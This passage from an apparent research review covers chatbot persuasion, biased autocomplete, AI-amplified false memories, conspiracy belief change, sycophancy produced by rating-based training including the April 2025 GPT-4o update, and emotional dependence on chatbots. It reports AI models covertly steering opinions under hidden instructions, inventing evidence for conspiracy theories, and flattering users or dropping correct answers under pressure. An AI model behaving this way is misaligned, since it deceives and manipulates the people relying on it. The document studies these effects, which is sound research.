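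Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had picked basic income because it bears on jobs and money, and halfway through they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. We can work out how much this matters. The instructions raised the share of users who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about

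0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The gap is probably due to how little the assistant said and how long ago it said it. In a typical hidden attempt, the assistant wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect was larger, about 0.14, among users who had an opening in the last day before the final survey, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal. Users whose conversations offered more openings did not change their minds more.

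The group whose assistant had hidden instructions also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it about as much during the study as everyone else. If a company made its assistant argue harder, the assistant would presumably persuade more people but also annoy more of them.

Laboratory results are a poor guide to how far chatbots are changing public opinion. An experiment measures the effect of a persuasive conversation, but to estimate the effect on a population we also need to know how often such conversations happen. In politics they seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. However, the assistant in their own study had no special training in persuasion, and a company could add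 such training. Their participants also knew that they were in a study.

The result is less reassuring about personal matters. The assistant had to slip basic income into conversations about other subjects, but a user who asks whether to leave her husband has raised the subject herself and may return to it every evening. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people who discussed a personal problem later reported following the advice.

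### Suggestions while writing

An AI writing assistant can influence the views people express as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side. Sentences written with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for that side as sentences written alone.

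In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effects were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in the two directions. Laziness explains some of the difference in the posts, because people who finished quickly leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But people who took four to six minutes to write five sentences leaned the same way, and participants wrote 63 per cent of all sentences entirely by themselves. Few participants noticed the bias. Even when the assistant opposed their own view, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

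The same group of researchers, led this time by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later tested whether people were only learning new arguments. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot explain the result.

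The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant also moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

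About 30 per cent of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their views also shifted towards the assistant's. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so this group probably started out further from the assistant's position than average. Comparing them with people who wrote alone may therefore understate the shift.

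It is unclear why writing alongside a biased assistant changes opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting it. They may also remember the assistant's arguments most easily when they answer the survey. If so, the effect might fade quickly. Neither experiment tested whether it lasted. The half-point shift was about the same as in the open conversation about basic income, and about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign. The writing experiments had the same advantages as other laboratory studies, since the researchers chose the topic, kept the suggestions coming and asked for opinions in the same session.

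Telling participants about the bias did not reduce its effect in the second experiment. Some learned about it before writing and others straight afterwards, but both groups' views shifted as much as those of participants who weren't told. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in an interview with Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,500 people in which a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the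 risk of AI error*, gave people a medical task and found that stressing the AI's error rate, rather than its accuracy, made them less likely to follow its wrong suggestions. People who expect bad arguments or mistakes from a chatbot can look out for them, but it may be much harder for a writer to tell which of her own thoughts began as a suggestion.

### False memories

Chatbots can also alter what people remember. Experiments on this build on the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes how a person recalls it. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates depended on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "collided". Psychologists explain such results by saying that people reconstruct a memory when they recall it and may include details they picked up later.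 A question can supply such a detail by taking it for granted.

Loftus also co-wrote *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with 200 people and a chatbot. The researchers showed the participants a silent film of an armed robbery and then asked most of them 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car. The robbers had come on foot, but someone trying to remember the camera may well accept that there was a car.

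One group answered these questions in a written survey, another with a scripted chatbot, and a third with a chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If a participant in the third group said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told her she was right, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised her attention to detail. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone answered questions about the film right afterward and again a week later.

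| Questioning | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so it made little difference that a chatbot was asking the questions. The praise and the invented details made things worse. (Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with their users, though nobody has told them to confirm that there was a getaway car.)

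Chan and colleagues emphasise that people who used the agreeing chatbot had just as many false memories after a week, and remained more confident in them than the control group were in theirs. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled over the same week, presumably because their memory of the film had faded, so the difference between the two groups shrank from 1.28 to 0.82 out of five. Some wrong answers may also not reflect false memories, since a participant who has just heard from what she believes is a police chatbot that there was a car may report one without remembering it.

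In a second experiment (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*), 180 people read an article. Some then read a misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details. Both produced false memories, but the chatbot produced significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that the researchers tested people immediately, and on an article that didn't matter to them personally. Neither experiment shows that a chatbot could change how someone remembers her own quarrel with a friend. She has far more to go on there, but may also have strong feelings about who started it.

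### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs by supplying facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated an experiment they first published in 2024, which had reduced belief in conspiracy theories far more than corrections usually do. A participant describes a conspiracy theory she finds convincing and explains why. A model condenses this into one statement, and she rates her confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then argues against the theory, answering her reasons with evidence, and she rates the statement again.

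Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first new study, and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, which used a newer model. Among people who chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, it fell by only 1.4 points. In the second study, 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false. Most of the others still leaned towards believing it, but with less confidence on average.

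The researchers then altered the conversation to see what made it work. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, the chatbot tried to inform rather than persuade, or kept its replies short. None of these changes made a detectable difference, although the study could have missed anything smaller than about six points, which is more than half of the full effect. A single message that addressed the participant's reasons, with no conversation, had about 79 per cent of the full effect. But when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or arguments, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

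These results count against the idea that evidence cannot change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Belief fell even in theories that participants called very important to their view of the world. It fell more among people who trusted AI more, but still dropped by about 11 points among those with low trust. The two original experiments probably overestimated the effect. They found effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, while a review cited by Velez and colleagues puts the average at 0.45 over nine trials. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

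People do not seem to learn much from chatbots about how to spot falsehoods. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the dialogues built no lasting skill at discernment. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial in three countries, a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also made them slightly less willing to share false claims, but so did static text and a set of links.

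A more serious limit is that the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after a conversation full of invented evidence.

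People also rated the chatbot as more informative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theories than when it argued against them. But in an experiment with a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The chatbot's arguments against a theory also had a large effect on the posts that participants wrote for a mock social network, while its arguments for one had little effect.

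Simple safeguards helped a lot. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief when it promoted the theories fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against them hardly changed, at 11.0 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Being convinced and being steered

The people who gave up conspiracy theories seem to have been open to reasons, because the chatbot lost most of its persuasive effect when it gave no reasons. The people who adopted conspiracy theories were also open to reasons, in a way, since they adjusted their beliefs to fit what looked like evidence. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt lied to.

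One way to tell whether a person was steered rather than convinced by good reasons is to ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion if the evidence had pointed the other way. A steered person would have, because somebody picked the conclusion first and found the arguments afterwards. By this test, the unrestricted GPT-4o steered people in both directions. Those who ended up closer to the truth did so because they happened to get the chatbot that was arguing for it. The instruction to be accurate made the outcome depend more on the evidence, but it did not make the participants better at judging that evidence.

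Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points when the chatbot promoted them with mostly accurate claims. Facts can mislead when someone else chooses which ones to mention. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes the same problem in people writing with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw.

The two groups also responded differently when they learned what had happened. Participants whom GPT-4o had talked into a conspiracy theory had a second conversation, in which the model admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell below its starting point, and the person who had been 99 per cent sure about the chemicals dropped to 10. The writers' views did not move back when they learned that their assistant was biased. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody rebutted the assistant's arguments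 for them. But this sort of influence may be hard to rebut. If a chatbot tells a woman that her friend repeated a secret out of envy, she can ask the friend, or remember that the friend has never envied her anything. But if it puts the word "betrayed" into the message she is writing, she may feel more betrayed without having any claim to check.

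## Why do chatbots agree with their users, and what does that do to judgement?

Chatbots tend to take the user's side, even though developers say they don't want them to flatter people. One cause is that developers train them on people's ratings.

### How ratings reward agreement

The Decoder quotes two answers to a Reddit user who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer explained that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o took the user's side and called their intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

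Suppose a developer shows both answers to the person who asked and records which one she prefers. The human answer is more useful, but accepting it means admitting a mistake. GPT-4o's answer is polite and excuses her mistake. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in her position choose GPT-4o's answer.

The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second program, called a preference model or reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual formula is

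chance that people choose reply A over reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The agreeing reply must score about 0.405 higher for the formula to give 60 per cent. The preference model's training data don't show whether people chose that reply because it was right or because it was pleasant. The chatbot then writes replies to new questions, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot.

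Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this last step can magnify a small bias. If every agreeing reply has one score and every correcting reply another, their result reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × difference in score)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a chatbot agreed half the time before training, its odds of agreeing were 1. With β at 5, an arbitrary value, those odds rise to about 7.6, so the chatbot agrees 88 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of raters preferred agreement. If raters prefer to be corrected, training makes the chatbot agree less often. A chatbot that never endorsed a particular error before training will not start doing so, because its odds of endorsing it were zero.

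Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available preference models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several drafts and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen draft agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

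*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that ratings might lead chatbots to agree with their users. The researchers tested five assistants, and all of them adjusted their answers to please the user. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often repeated the user's wrong attribution.

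Sharma and colleagues then analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which one people chose, although no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful replies. The researchers then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the false reply, because the plain correction gave no reasons and the researchers had picked each false reply from 4,096 drafts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

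### Agreement that ratings do not explain

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, assessed both whether the user's claim deserved agreement and whether people preferred the more agreeable reply. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the split was about 59 to 41, but much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

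The raters and their instructions also mattered. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people from five countries favoured the less agreeable reply by two points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them. It does, but Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that even a weak preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough.

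*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious problem for that explanation. Before using ratings, developers usually train a model to imitate example replies. Yang and colleagues tested three small models after each stage of training, measuring how often they dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions and took the user's side in personal matters. After training on example replies alone, every model already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it had after training on ratings. The ratings raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

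However, many of the example replies came from other chatbots that developers had already trained on ratings. Yang and colleagues therefore could not rule out that a habit raters rewarded in one model passes to the next through these examples. Even so, their result means that a developer who fixes only the ratings will probably leave most of the sycophancy in place.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with somebody else, placed in the same position, also increased it, so information about the user does not fully explain the effect.

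### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April 2025 added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

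Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was giving what VentureBeat (2025) called "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg account of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it provided.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured how much people liked a model that had become more sycophantic.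 Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who asked the question also rates the reply, as happens with the thumbs buttons.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy.

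OpenAI's account supports the idea that user ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but the company changed several things at once and did not report the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report the largest comparison of chatbots with human advisers. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. Human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39 per cent of the advice requests, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest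 acts, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, but this appears to be a difference in percentage points. It covers the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned. The advice figure leaves out replies that took no clear position, so it counts only 885 of about 3,000 replies for a typical model. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in various ways.

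The endorsements were often subtle. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini and found that it sided with the user on 72 to 80 per cent of opinion questions with two possible answers, where an impartial model would average 50. They also gave it 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side, and in 25 per cent of them it told both people they were not at fault. When a user repeatedly defended a wrong answer to a factual question, the model ended with the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Instructing it to put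 accuracy before agreement raised this to 82 per cent, so the model was often able to answer correctly but agreed with the user instead.

Such percentages depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment with ten earlier models in which just asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers. It also cites an experiment in which sycophancy changed substantially when the user phrased a view as a question instead of a statement.

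### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. (Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of them in a preprint of the same title.) In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit in which the community had blamed the person who posted, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

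Everyone then rated how right they had been, whether they should apologise or otherwise repair things, and what they thought of the adviser. The table shows the difference in ratings, on scales of about seven points, between people the reply supported and people it criticised.

| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
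|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants with a supportive chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. Participants with an imagined quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a supportive one.

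The experiments had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as support. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of each difference came from support and how much from criticism. Perhaps the supportive chatbot changed nobody's mind and the critical one made people more contrite. The critical reply matched the community's verdict in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had established who was to blame in the live chats. The critical chatbot there condemned everyone assigned to it, presumably including some who had nothing to apologise for.

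Cheng and colleagues suggest that supportive replies work by focusing users on themselves. These replies mentioned the other person less often and considered that person's point of view less. If a chatbot tells the woman with the angry message that her hurt is understandable and says nothing about why her friend might have talked, she has no new reason to ring the friend. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory. A chatbot instructed to justify one person will naturally say less about the other, and the researchers did not test a chatbot that supports the user while also discussing the other person.

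### Confidence and extreme opinions

If agreement makes people more certain they were right in a quarrel, it might also make their opinions more extreme. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which talking about politics with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. They also cite work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

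Their own results are more mixed. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini. Each person got either the ordinary model, one told to be objective, or one that was mildly or strongly sycophantic. People changed their rating of the policy in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version they had. The objective version seemed better at creating doubt. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with it and 3.6 per cent with the ordinary model, though the evidence that the versions differed overall was borderline after correction for the number of tests. The sycophantic versions did not make people detectably more confident than the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic.

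In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 settings. Sycophantic AI advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although experts had predicted that it would push them apart. Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from how the advice varies. Someone who expects a chatbot to like every business plan will learn little from "great idea" but quite a lot from "great idea, though the rent looks high".

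This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared support with condemnation. Their experiments fixed the supportive adviser's view in advance, so there was little variation to learn from. Ordinary chatbots mix agreement with information about the decision, and the information may matter more than the agreement. The information probably matters less in a quarrel, because most of what the chatbot has about the quarrel came from the user.

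### Warmth, agreement and flattery

Studies of sycophancy often mix warmth (a friendly tone), agreement (endorsing what the user believes or did) and flattery (praise for the user or her work). A chatbot can be warm without agreeing, such as when it kindly tells a user she was wrong, and it can also agree with her in a cold tone.

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately from agreement by making half the replies sound like a close friend and half like a machine. Tone made no detectable difference to whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair things, so a colder chatbot that still took the user's side would probably do as much damage. It also didn't matter whether participants thought the adviser was human, although they trusted the supposed human more.

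Developers who train a chatbot to sound friendlier may unintentionally make it agree more with its users. According to the title of a *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

A chatbot that flatters its users doesn't always give in to them on facts. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece. When the remark changed the feedback, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini became more positive 95 per cent of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version 90 per cent. But when repeatedly challenged on facts, the strongly sycophantic version kept only 9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary one. Testing only for flattery would have made the two look about equally sycophantic.

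### If people want validation

Agreement can comfort people, and they seem to like it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to return to the chatbot. One might think that adults are entitled to an adviser who takes their side, as many already have in a sister or an old friend.

But a person who rings her sister for sympathy knows that sympathy is what she will get. Participants with the supportive chatbot called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as participants with the critical one did. Each participant used only one kind of chatbot, so nobody in these experiments chose validation over criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people allow for some flattery on average, but they may still not recognise it in a particular reply about their own marriage.

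A chatbot's agreement also affects people who never chose to use it, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the experiments, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that friction with other people is unpleasant but "we learn from it". None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether they stop learning, or whether the comfort lasts. *Alignment Without Understanding*, a 2025 review, predicts support in the short term but overconfidence and emotional dependence later.

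The objection does hold when the situation calls for comfort. Someone whose father has just died doesn't need a chatbot to examine her account of their last conversation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly don't count acknowledging a person's experience as sycophancy.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep chatbots agreeable, but less reason to make them more agreeable than they already are. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model. Taking agreement away did lower the ratings. On five-point scales, the objective version scored about 0.8 lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust, even though its instructions told it to be respectful. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it. If the problem was how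 it was expressed, a chatbot could gently tell the woman that her friend may have a point, and she might still come back.

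## When does regular use become dependence?

A person can use a chatbot heavily without being dependent on it. A translator may work with one for six hours a day and never think of it on holiday, while someone else may talk to one for twenty minutes each night and be unable to sleep when the service is down. Hours of use don't show whether a chatbot is hard to give up or what it has displaced.

Better evidence of dependence would be that a person is distressed when she loses access, wants to go on using the chatbot after she has stopped enjoying it, sees less of other people, or can no longer do alone what she used to. Each of these signs can also be harmless. For example, people are upset when a favourite café closes, and hardly anyone minds having forgotten long division. The signs needn't occur together. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided may feel no attachment to the software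 that writes it.

### Heavy users

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT's emotional effects. In one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of the users they sampled talked to ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

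The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 had been among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. These heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Even among them, only a minority called it a friend. The survey was a pop-up that users could ignore, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

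In the other study, a trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. People who spent more time with it ended the trial lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on questionnaires about emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers allowed for each person's earlier scores.

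The trial can't show that the extra time caused any of this, because participants chose how long to talk. A bad month may lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to see her friends less. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

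The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the type of topic. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But people talked to the expressive voice for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and longer use went with worse scores. Comparing people at equal usage therefore leaves out any harm a more engaging voice might do by keeping them talking longer. Unexpectedly, dependence among heavy users was higher in those who discussed impersonal subjects, such as how historical events shaped technology, than in those who could talk about anything, so dependence may not require intimate conversation.

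### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a gambler can want to keep playing long after it stops being fun. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking can also separate when people use relationship-seeking chatbots, which joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and signal a personal interest in the user.

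To measure the effect, the researchers had to control how strongly the model behaved like this. Written instructions are unreliable, because a participant can undo them by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. So they changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant, and had a program search for a list of numbers with a particular property. Adding it at one layer had to make the friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it had to make the distant ones more likely. This list is a steering vector, and a multiplier, λ, sets its strength:

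adjusted numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The model's behavior was most relationship-seeking at λ = 1, cold and formal at λ = −1, and unchanged at λ = 0.

The main trial included 2,028 UK adults, representative by age, gender and race. Each was randomly assigned one of five settings and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later. The table compares people with the friendly settings (λ above 0) and people with the cold ones (λ below 0). The results are averages over the month, except for future intentions, which the researchers compared at the end.

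| Rating | Friendly minus cold (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the cold ones. Even so, sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with the friendly versions.

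Excitement can also fade while attachment grows in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues argue that this case is different because participants felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the decline was faster with the friendly versions. Sadness at parting and liking both rose over the month in 45 per cent of participants. In another 23 per cent, sadness rose while liking fell, which is the pattern the researchers associate with dependence. The friendly versions made that pattern more common by about four percentage points. This classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed.

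The trial may not have measured wanting. Its main measure was how strongly people agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were finished. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid study that 93 per cent said they had enjoyed. A better test would be whether people sought out the chatbot when nobody was paying them.

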